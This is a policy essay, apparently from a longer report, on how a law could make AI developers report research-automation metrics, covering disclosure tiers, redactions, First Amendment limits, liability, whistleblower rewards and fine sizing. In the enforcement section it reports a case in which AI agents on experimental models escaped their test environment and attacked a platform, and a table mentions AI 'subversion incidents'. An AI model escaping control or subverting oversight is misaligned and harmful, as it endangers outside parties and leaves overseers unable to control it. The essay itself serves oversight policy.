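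The share of AI-written code that a person reviewed also needs to be paired with a second metric, because staff can raise the share by approving changes without reading them. This would reduce the median time per review, and more defects would probably turn up later. Staff could leave pages open to make reviews look longer, but the defects would be harder to hide.

People can game the second metric as well. At Wells Fargo, some employees moved customers' money into unauthorised accounts to make the accounts look used. A regulator could make this harder by choosing a few extra checks after the quarter ends, so that staff cannot arrange their work to suit them. These checks would use records that developers already have to keep.

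## Deciding who sees which figures

The records that expose gaming would also interest a developer's competitors. A reporting law can handle this by giving different readers different versions of a figure:

- The public sees headline figures, with their definitions and margins of error.
- A regulator receives breakdowns and supporting data in confidence.
- An accredited outside evaluator examines raw records, internal models and methods at the developer's offices.
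- For the most sensitive figures, the public sees only an industry total that names no company.

A developer that wants to keep a figure from the public should have to show what harm publishing it would cause, because outsiders cannot check a figure that is withheld from them.

### The competitive cost of publishing

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) explains why a company might withhold even fairly good news. Publishing a figure that helps competitors lowers the company's value, and investors know this. Suppose a developer's shares are equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100, and publishing the figure that reveals their value would cost the company $15 a share. A developer whose shares are worth $90 publishes, which leaves them worth $75. A developer whose shares are worth $25 stays silent, because publishing would leave them worth only $10.

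Developers worth more than $30 publish their figures, and the rest stay silent. A developer worth exactly $30 is left with $15 after paying the $15 cost of publishing. It would also get $15 by staying silent, because silent developers are worth $0 to $30 and investors pay the average. If the cost of publishing rises to $40, the cut-off rises to $80. If the cost is $50 or more, nobody publishes, and investors learn nothing from silence.

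A mandate gets the figures published, but the companies still bear the disadvantages of disclosure, and their research may suffer. In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019) studied European rules that require companies above certain thresholds to publish their financial statements. The requirement reduced the number of innovating companies and the average company's spending on innovation, but not the industry's total spending. Competitors, suppliers and customers learned from the published accounts, and larger companies benefited most. Innovation became concentrated among fewer, mostly larger companies. According to a VoxEU column on the study, competitors can use a company's profit margins, cost structure and research spending to help decide where to invest.

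AI laws already exempt small developers through revenue thresholds, which should avoid much of this harm. Society usually benefits when competitors learn from one another, but this is a bigger concern in AI than in most industries. If a leading developer's reports showed its rivals how to automate their research, the reporting duty would speed up the process it was meant to monitor. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's assessment.

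That reason applies much more strongly to methods than to rates. If a rival reads that Anthropic's acceleration factor is about 2, it learns that automation seems to be working, but not which tools or training techniques produced the gain. Publishing the number still carries some risk, because it could lead the rival to spend more on research agents. Anthropic evidently accepted that risk, since it let METR publish the factor while withholding the evidence behind it.

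Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, think most frontier developers in the United States and China already understand industry-level technical metrics well. They argue that the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial sensitivity, though they would protect some details of new breakthroughs. But they would limit public mandates to subjects such as risk management and leave other disclosures voluntary. A developer could therefore still leave out an unfavorable figure.

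### Placing the metrics

Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of each of their 14 metrics, and a drafter can usefully check those ratings against what developers have already published. For example, the paper rates the distribution of computing power as highly sensitive, because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing how much computing power they used to train their models. Yet Anthropic has published the share of its research computing that goes to safety. A drafter can therefore often split a metric into a public version and a more detailed confidential one.

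The table proposes such a split. The ratings come from Chan and colleagues, who do not rate the acceleration factor or the AI-led share.

| Figure | Sensitivity | Public version | Confidential version for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration factor | Not rated | Estimate and interval | Every estimate the developer calculated |
| AI-led share | Not rated | Share for the whole company | Shares by team and stage of research |
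| Research test scores | Low | Scores for each model | Scores on private test questions |
| Staff surveys | Low | Questions and spread of answers | Answers by team |
| Capital share | Moderate | Annual percentage | Quarterly amounts |
| Defects in AI output | Moderate to high | Share of AI-written code that a person reviewed | Defects by severity and level of review |
| Subversion incidents | Moderate to high | Number at each level of severity | What the AI did and how staff found out |
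| Permission list | Moderate to high | Summary of actions that need no approval | Full list, with exceptions |
| Compute distribution | High | Safety share now, full percentages after a year | Full split in chip-hours |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | High | Industry summary | Answers for each type of decision |

The one-year delay is better than rounding. If agents' share of the example developer's computing rose from 15% to 19%, both figures would round to 20% and readers would miss the rise. The Federal Reserve similarly waits about two years to name the banks that borrow from its emergency lending facility, because naming them at once could start a run.

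The evaluator could examine the records behind any row, but those records should stay on the developer's systems. A government database holding every developer's methods would be an obvious target for spies. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole earnings announcements that companies had not yet published. According to the SEC, traders used them to make at least $4.1 million.

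Chan and colleagues suggest industry totals for high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute distribution and capital share. But with so few developers, a total would do little to hide each one's figures, especially if one very large developer accounted for most of it. A total for AI computing power would probably fail the test that US antitrust agencies applied until 2023 to surveys of prices and wages in health care. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey if an outside party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each figure, with none accounting for more than 25% of it.

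The regulator could reveal less by publishing only a count of companies. For example, it could report that at three of five developers, managers had approved an AI system's recommendation for a large training run without changing it. The public would learn how common the practice was, but not which developers followed it.

### Calls for wider access

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed an agreement between the United States and China that would make far more public (discussed in *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra 2026). Under it, researchers everywhere could read each company's training code and repeat its experiments. Only model weights, customer data and a few other sensitive items would stay secret.

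Cotra supports the idea partly because of METR's experience preparing an earlier report on risks at several AI companies. The evaluators had to write their questions in advance and make clear how each one related to misalignment, so they could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff vetted the answers. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss all the information. When the evaluators could finally consult more peers, those peers raised many new considerations.

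That experience counts against any system of restricted access, including the one proposed here. But Cotra concedes that full transparency would destroy the companies' extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the US lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on third-party auditing. A drafter could reduce what is lost by restricting access by giving accredited evaluators the right to ask open-ended questions and letting evaluators from different organisations discuss confidential evidence.

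Legislators have also begun asking for what Anthropic withheld. On 27 November, a House of Commons committee asked the company for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later, citing the company's earlier reasons, but called the redactions a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed the congressional subpoena that Mowshowitz endorsed.

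The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. Byrne recognised the case against publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still give the committee a copy in confidence, and asked for one by 11 December.

Byrne is right that a risk from publishing evidence does not justify withholding it from everyone. But a committee of politicians is a poor place to keep trade secrets and may lack the staff to interpret them. In the United States, the Constitution also protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they reveal in debate. A regulator with secure premises and technical staff would be a safer recipient, and legislators could question the regulator about its findings.

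As Fist and colleagues describe it, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would have developers periodically send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary like the one California requires. The summary would not have to include any automation metrics.

### Confidential treatment of contracts

Securities law has a procedure for protecting commercial secrets. Listed companies must file their important contracts with the SEC, which publishes them. Until 2019, a company that wanted to black out a price or a formula generally had to apply for permission. Now it can do so without permission if the term is not material and is of a type that the company treats as private. It must mark each omission, and SEC staff can ask for the full text and a justification.

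The materiality condition is the most useful part for AI. A company cannot redact a term that investors need, even if competitors would benefit from seeing it. Under a similar condition, a developer could withhold the details of a training technique but not its acceleration factor. A regulator applying this test to METR's assessment would probably have rejected many of Anthropic's redactions, since they covered evidence central to the conclusions. Securities law would then require publication, but an AI law could instead require developers to give such evidence only to the regulator and the evaluator.

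Redactions also make investors more cautious. In *Redacted Disclosure* (2006), Verrecchia and Joseph Weber found that shares cost more to trade when companies blacked out parts of their contracts, apparently because traders feared that the other party knew more than they did.

An AI law should make three changes to the procedure. The regulator should be able to see the full text without asking, because it has to decide whether each redaction is justified. Each redaction should have a stated reason and an expiry date, since a training technique that is valuable today may be common knowledge in a year. The statute should exempt the confidential version from public records requests, as California's does. The Supreme Court made it easier for federal agencies to refuse such requests when it held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that they can withhold commercial information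 that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy.

### Private briefings

Even a good system of confidential reports would fail if developers could privately give favoured people better figures. Before 2000, executives of listed companies often told selected analysts how the quarter was going before they told anyone else. The SEC's Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") banned this practice. A company that deliberately gives material information to investors or market professionals must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish the information promptly, generally within 24 hours or before the next day's trading. The rule exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential.

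*Sell-Side School Ties* (2010), by Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy, provides good evidence that Regulation FD worked. It examined stock recommendations by analysts who had attended the same university as a company's senior managers. Before the rule, these recommendations outperformed others by 9.36% a year. Afterwards the advantage almost disappeared in the United States, but it persisted in the United Kingdom, where the rules had not changed in the same way.

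*SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* (2007), by Armando Gomes, Gary Gorton and Leonardo Madureira, found that the rule also had drawbacks for small companies, which lost analysts' attention and had to pay more to raise money. Frontier developers are unlikely to lack attention, so the same may not happen to them.

Regulation FD does not cover private companies, so OpenAI can show its investors an acceleration factor that it has never published. An AI law could require developers to publish any mandated metric, or a more recent or precise version of one, at the same time as they give it to investors or major customers. Securities law exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential, and those people generally may not trade on it. But an investor in a private developer could sign the same agreement and still use the figure to decide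 whether to join the next funding round. The AI law's exemption should therefore be narrower, covering only people who need the data to do their work, such as evaluators, lawyers and contractors.

Briefings for officials need different treatment, because a developer that had to publish everything it told them would stop giving them early warnings. But if nobody kept track, the developer could confide in sympathetic officials and give the others only the standard report. It should record which figures it gave to which office, and send the same figures to every agency that receives its confidential reports. If the example developer told one official that its acceleration factor had probably passed 2, it would also have to tell the regulator, which would then know that the reported 1.8 was out of date.

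### What a US law can compel

The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say as well as what it can forbid. Courts have long accepted mandatory financial statements with little discussion of free speech, but they may not be as accepting of an AI safety law.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs. Under this test, a state can require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.

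The Court limited this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own and because abortion was a controversial subject. It added that it was not questioning purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

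Under the SEC's conflict-minerals rule, some companies had to report on their supply chains and state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014, reaffirmed in 2015), a federal appeals court struck down the required phrase because it forced companies to condemn their own products morally, but the court left the rest of the reporting duty in place.

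Two 2024 Ninth Circuit decisions are closer to AI. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law requiring large social media companies to report whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional because it made companies take positions on controversial subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. Companies would have given those assessments to the state in confidence, so a court can block a self-assessment requirement even when the results are not public.

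The challenge to California's climate laws suggests a similar distinction between numbers and opinions. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report their financial risks from climate change. In August 2025, a district judge refused to suspend either law. That November, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 while it considered the appeal but left SB 253 in force. The court gave no reasons, so the order is only weak evidence of how it would treat other laws.

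Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued, arguing that the law compelled it to speak and would destroy its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The ruling is preliminary but encouraging for laws that require companies to disclose facts in summary form.

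### Wordings likely to survive

No court has ruled on a duty to report research automation metrics, so these prospects are estimates based on the decisions above.

| Requirement | Prospects in court |
|---|---|
| Report the share of AI-written code that a person reviewed | Good, because it is a count |
| Report the AI-led share under the regulator's definition | Good, if raters usually agree |
| Report an acceleration factor by a prescribed method, with its interval | Fairly good, though the factor is partly an estimate |
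| Give the reason for changing a definition | Fairly good |
| Give the probability of passing a factor of 2 within a year | Uncertain, because it is a prediction |
| Assess whether automated research endangers the public | Poor |
| Declare that research is "not under adequate human control" | Very poor |

A requirement that companies explain their decisions is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one might expect. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), a federal appeals court held that the SEC could make companies explain why they were buying back their own shares, because the explanation was factual and uncontroversial. The court later threw the rule out because of flaws in the SEC's economic analysis.

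Of the useful requirements, compulsory forecasts are the most exposed to legal challenge. A drafter could put them in a separate clause and state that the rest of the law stands if a court strikes that clause down. As a fallback, the law could require the developer to hand over any forecast it had already made, which is closer to inspecting business records than to compelling an opinion. The same approach works for risk assessments, and California's SB 53 already does roughly this for assessments of risk from internal use.

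The names of the metrics also matter, because a developer will find it harder to object to reporting "work at level 4" than "progress toward recursive self-improvement", which it could call a political label. Letting developers add commentary below the required table also helps, because they can dispute what readers might conclude from the numbers.

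## Attaching liability and enforcing the duty

A reporting duty that survives a constitutional challenge will still fail if breaking it costs companies less than obeying it. A drafter has to decide what an enforcer must prove and how much a violation should cost. US securities law is strictest about the documents companies use to sell shares and more lenient about most of what they publish afterwards.

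### What a plaintiff must prove

Section 11 of the Securities Act (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*) imposes the strictest liability. An investor who bought shares under a registration statement generally has to show only that the statement contained a material falsehood or left out a required material fact. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its main defences are that the buyer already knew the truth or that the shares lost value for some other reason. Directors, underwriters and others who share the liability can escape it by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement.

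The Supreme Court compared Section 11 liability with liability for fraud in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983). A company had sold about $4.4 million of securities to build a Texas motor speedway and filed for bankruptcy 13 months later. The buyers sued most of the participants in the offering, including an accounting firm, for fraud. The Court allowed the fraud claims even if Section 11 also covered the conduct, but it required the buyers to prove scienter. By contrast, it described a company's liability under Section 11 as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

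Fraud suits under Rule 10b-5 are much harder to win. Since *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), investors must allege facts that make fraud at least as plausible as an innocent explanation, and they must do so before they can see the company's internal documents. *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) requires them to show that the falsehood caused their loss, not merely that they paid too much.

Between offerings, liability also depends on whether a company "files" a document with the SEC or only "furnishes" it. Section 18 of the 1934 Act covers false statements in filed documents, but investors rarely use it because they must prove that they relied on the particular statement. Furnished information, such as most quarterly earnings announcements, is exempt from Section 18. Section 11 doesn't cover it either, unless the company incorporates it into a registration statement, but Rule 10b-5 still applies.

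| Provision | What it covers | What the investor proves about the company's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | Registration statements | Nothing |
| Section 18 | Filed documents | Nothing, but the company can escape by proving good faith and ignorance of the falsehood |
| Rule 10b-5 | Any statement, including furnished ones | Intent or recklessness |

An AI law should also vary liability, but by type of figure. It can reasonably hold a developer liable for a wrong count of chip-hours or reviewed code changes without proof of intent. But an acceleration factor is an estimate, and one reported as 1.8 may turn out to be 2.1 even though everyone did their work properly. For estimates, the developer should be liable if it departed from the prescribed method or published a figure it did not believe.

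New metrics also need a trial period. When the SEC began requiring companies to tag their financial statements in a machine-readable format in 2009, it limited their liability for tagging errors for about two years if they had tried in good faith to comply and promptly corrected mistakes. An AI regulator could do the same for the first four quarters of each new metric.

A drafter should be more careful about extending strict liability to outside assessors. Section 11 covers accountants, engineers and other experts who agree to be named as having certified part of a registration statement. In 2010 Congress removed an exemption that had protected credit rating agencies. The agencies refused to be named, which briefly stopped sales of some bonds that had to disclose their ratings, until the SEC agreed not to enforce the requirement. Few organisations can assess a frontier developer, so a similar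 refusal could leave an AI law without enough assessors. The law should therefore make assessors liable only for knowing or reckless falsehoods.

### Why private lawsuits fit badly

Investors can sue because share prices make their losses measurable. Suppose the example developer sells shares at $80, then admits that it overstated its AI-led share, and the price falls to $60. A buyer who sues under Section 11 starts with a claim for $20 a share. If the developer proves that $12 of the fall came from a general drop in technology stocks, the buyer recovers $8 a share.

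A California resident who read the same false figure has no equivalent loss. They might have supported a different law or worried more about AI, but no court could convert that into a dollar amount. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people need a concrete injury to seek damages in federal court, even if a company has broken a statute meant to protect them.

Two Supreme Court decisions from 1998 show what a private lawsuit could still achieve. In *FEC v. Akins*, the Court let voters sue for information that they said an organisation was legally required to disclose. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, it rejected an environmental group's suit over a manufacturer's late reports on hazardous chemicals, because the manufacturer had filed the reports before the group sued and any penalties would have gone to the government. An AI law could therefore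 let members of the public sue for a figure that a developer was required to publish but withheld, though federal courts have since become stricter about such claims. The public would still depend on the government to punish a developer for publishing a false figure.

California's unfair competition law similarly separates public and private enforcement. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, and they can obtain court orders and restitution but not damages. Only public prosecutors can seek civil penalties. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under this law. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks an injunction. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) describes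 the suit as a bid to block the companies' development of AI models.

The nonprofits cited a warning in Anthropic's amended share-offering document, filed two days earlier, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that frank reports help its opponents. A legislature could reduce that worry by keeping the confidential version of a report out of private damages suits, much as federal law does with the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports. The public version should remain usable in those suits, since the developer chose its wording knowing that anyone could read it.

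### Public enforcers

State attorneys general are willing to sue AI developers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight separate but coordinated state lawsuits announced on 14 October. The states used the same lawyers and repeated long passages of text, so a state without AI specialists can apparently join such an effort with few resources.

California's own case against OpenAI is closer to a disclosure case. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that the company tested such models under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped the test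 environment. No court has ruled on these claims.

California had trouble getting the facts. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. According to the complaint, OpenAI did admit to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a law had required OpenAI to report a quarterly count of these incidents, the state would have had that number without an investigation, and refusing to supply it would have been a simple violation.

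An agency needs the power to inspect records as well as to sue. It should also be able to fine a developer for an overdue report without a trial. A federal AI regulator would probably have to take accusations of knowing falsehood to court, because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that a company accused of securities fraud is entitled to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties. This federal right to a jury in civil cases does not bind the states, but many state constitutions contain their own version.

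### Whether liability encourages or chills disclosure

Companies often argue that the threat of lawsuits makes them disclose less. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found evidence for this in derivative suits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made these suits harder to bring by requiring shareholders to always ask the board to act first. Companies covered by the new laws then issued more earnings forecasts and voluntary reports, and wrote longer discussions of their results.

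*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* used the same laws and found that companies also invested more in research and produced more valuable patents. The threat of lawsuits may therefore have discouraged some useful research. A legislature that fears AI research is moving too fast might consider this a benefit.

A 1999 Ninth Circuit ruling had the opposite effect on disclosure. It unexpectedly made securities fraud suits harder to bring by requiring plaintiffs to show deliberate recklessness, when ordinary recklessness was enough elsewhere. Joel Houston, Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Lai Wei used this ruling in a 2019 study (design summarised in Plausibly Exogenous, *Litigation Risk*, 2024). The American Accounting Association, which published the study, reports that companies facing less litigation risk were less likely to issue earnings forecasts and issued them less often.

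The results differ partly because they concern different kinds of lawsuits. *Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment* (2023) notes that fraud class actions concern what a company disclosed, while derivative suits can concern any misconduct by managers. A company can lower its risk of a fraud suit by publishing bad news early, but disclosure gives less protection against a suit over a bad decision. The same study found that companies disclosed more often after the derivative-suit laws, but the gap between better- and worse-informed investors widened. The longer and more frequent reports may not have told investors much.

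For an AI law, this suggests penalising false or missing figures without making developers liable for what the figures reveal. If honestly reporting a falling review rate led directly to a fine for inadequate review, developers would have a strong reason to distort the number. Officials should still be able to order precautions. The studies are most relevant to the commentary and extra metrics that developers publish by choice, because companies cannot lawfully omit a required figure to avoid a lawsuit.

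### How frauds come to light

A penalty has no effect on a developer that expects never to be caught, and regulators uncover only a minority of reported frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection depended on many people outside the usual system of investors, auditors and the SEC. In the paper's 2007 version, employees revealed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14%, the media 14% and the SEC 6%.

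Employees would probably matter even more at AI developers, where outsiders see so little. But employees have a lot to lose, including shares that would fall in value if a scandal became public. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity if they refused to sign exit agreements that barred them from criticising the company. It later released former employees from that restriction.

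Money can offset some of this risk. Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for reporting frauds against the government increased detection without producing more frivolous suits. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in securities cases with sanctions above $1 million. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) puts total awards to date at more than $2.2 billion.

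The rewards are unpredictable, however, for an engineer deciding whether to risk a career. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC annual report confirms decline in whistleblower award payments* reports awards of $600 million in fiscal year 2023, $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, though payments later recovered to more than $88 million by Whistleblower Network News' count.

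The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects whistleblowers but does not pay them. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a reasonable belief that the developer has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

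But the act's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who rates research tasks and notices that managers are changing the ratings may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The California Assembly notes that legislators removed contractors from the bill. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, protects contractors. A reporting law should protect anyone who helps produce or check a figure, because developers could otherwise give that work to people it doesn't protect.

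The mandate should also pay whistleblowers, but not with the SEC's formula, which awards at most 30% of the sanctions collected and only when sanctions exceed $1 million. The fine for a single violation of SB 53 is capped at $1 million, so it would not exceed that threshold, and 30% of it would be only $300,000. Rewards from a fund financed by developer fees could be large enough to matter even when the fine is small. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which has passed the US Senate, would create a programme to reward whistleblowers who report breaches of export controls.

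### What a fine deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of being caught and fined, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from breaking the law. The economist Gary Becker introduced this way of analysing penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). With a 50% chance of detection, California's $1 million maximum deters only gains below $500,000. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million.

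A 50% chance may also be optimistic. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated in *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* that only about a third of frauds at large US companies are detected. The table applies both rates to a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving officials misleading information.

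| Maximum fine | Amount | Largest gain deterred at 50% detection | Largest gain deterred at one-third detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.33 million |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $300 million | $150 million | $100 million |

Suppose the developer had to leave a tenth of its research computing idle for 90 days if it reported an acceleration factor above 2. If all its research computing costs $20 million a day, a false report would save it $180 million. California's maximum penalty is negligible by comparison. Even the EU's maximum would deter the developer only if the chance of detection were above 60%, and regulators seldom impose the maximum.

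California's total could be higher if a false figure counted as a new violation in every report that repeated it. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a drafter should specify this. The act prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework, but there is some doubt about which falsehoods that covers. A false claim to be below the framework's acceleration threshold would arguably qualify, but an inflated AI-led share in a press release might not.

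Market losses can be a much larger deterrent than fines. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that the SEC pursued for misreporting their finances. It estimated that the companies' losses from damaged reputations were more than 7.5 times their total legal penalties. Customers, lenders and investors apparently demanded better terms from companies they no longer trusted.

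Those losses depend on who was harmed. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies caught polluting lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which suggests little reputational loss. The victims of pollution are often not the polluter's customers, so they cannot punish it by buying elsewhere. Misleading investors about automation could be very expensive for a listed developer. But hiding a loss of oversight that mostly endangers other people may resemble pollution, so the law cannot count on the market to punish it.

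### Matching penalties to conduct

A drafter could use the following scale. The percentages are illustrative.

| Conduct | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Honest error that the developer corrects within 15 days of discovery | No penalty |
| Missing or late figure | 0.01% of annual turnover for each day |
| Error from failing to make reasonable checks | Up to 0.5% of annual turnover |
| Knowing or reckless falsehood, or destruction of records | Up to 5% of annual turnover |

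US environmental law offers a precedent for forgiving prompt corrections. The Environmental Protection Agency generally waives the punitive part of a penalty if a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule. SB 53 exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. It lets developers amend an incident report but does not require them to correct one that turns out to be wrong.

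The exemption needs limits, because a developer could otherwise publish a falsely favorable figure and correct it after press coverage fades. It should apply only if the developer reports the error before an outsider raises it and records show when staff discovered it. A developer that keeps making the same error should also lose the exemption, even if it claims the error was honest.

The penalty for withholding a figure has to be lower than the expected penalty for falsifying it, or developers will prefer to lie. The developer with $10 billion in turnover would owe $90 million for a figure that is 90 days late. A knowing falsehood would cost it up to $500 million, or an expected $250 million at a 50% chance of detection. If the chance of detection were only 10%, the expected cost of lying would fall to $50 million, less than the penalty for reporting late. Raising the late penalty would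 then strengthen the incentive to lie unless the regulator also improved its inspections.

A $90 million penalty would not stop a developer from withholding its acceleration factor to avoid $180 million in idle computing. The law should therefore treat a missing factor as above the threshold until the developer supplies it. Any precautions would begin the day the report was due, so the developer would gain nothing by waiting.

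Company fines fall mainly on shareholders, who may have known nothing about a false report. Recovering executives' pay puts some of the cost on the people who certified the figures. An SEC rule adopted in 2022 requires listed companies to recover up to three years of bonuses that executives received because of accounting errors, whether or not the executives were at fault. The rule covers only pay linked to financial measures, including the share price, so it would not apply to a bonus for meeting an automation target.

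Suppose the example developer's head of research earns a bonus of $100,000 for every percentage point by which the AI-led share exceeds 20%. A reported share of 30% produces a bonus of $1 million. If an assessor finds that the true share was 25%, the bonus should have been $500,000, and the company recovers the other $500,000. No one has to prove that the head of research lied. If the head of research did knowingly lie, the law could require recovery of the whole bonus.

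Clawing back pay can also change how managers manipulate figures. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (2015), by Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen, Tai-Yuan Chen and Yangxin Yu, found that companies with clawback policies manipulated accounting estimates less but real business decisions more. A similar shift followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so developers would do better not to tie bonuses to the AI-led share at all.
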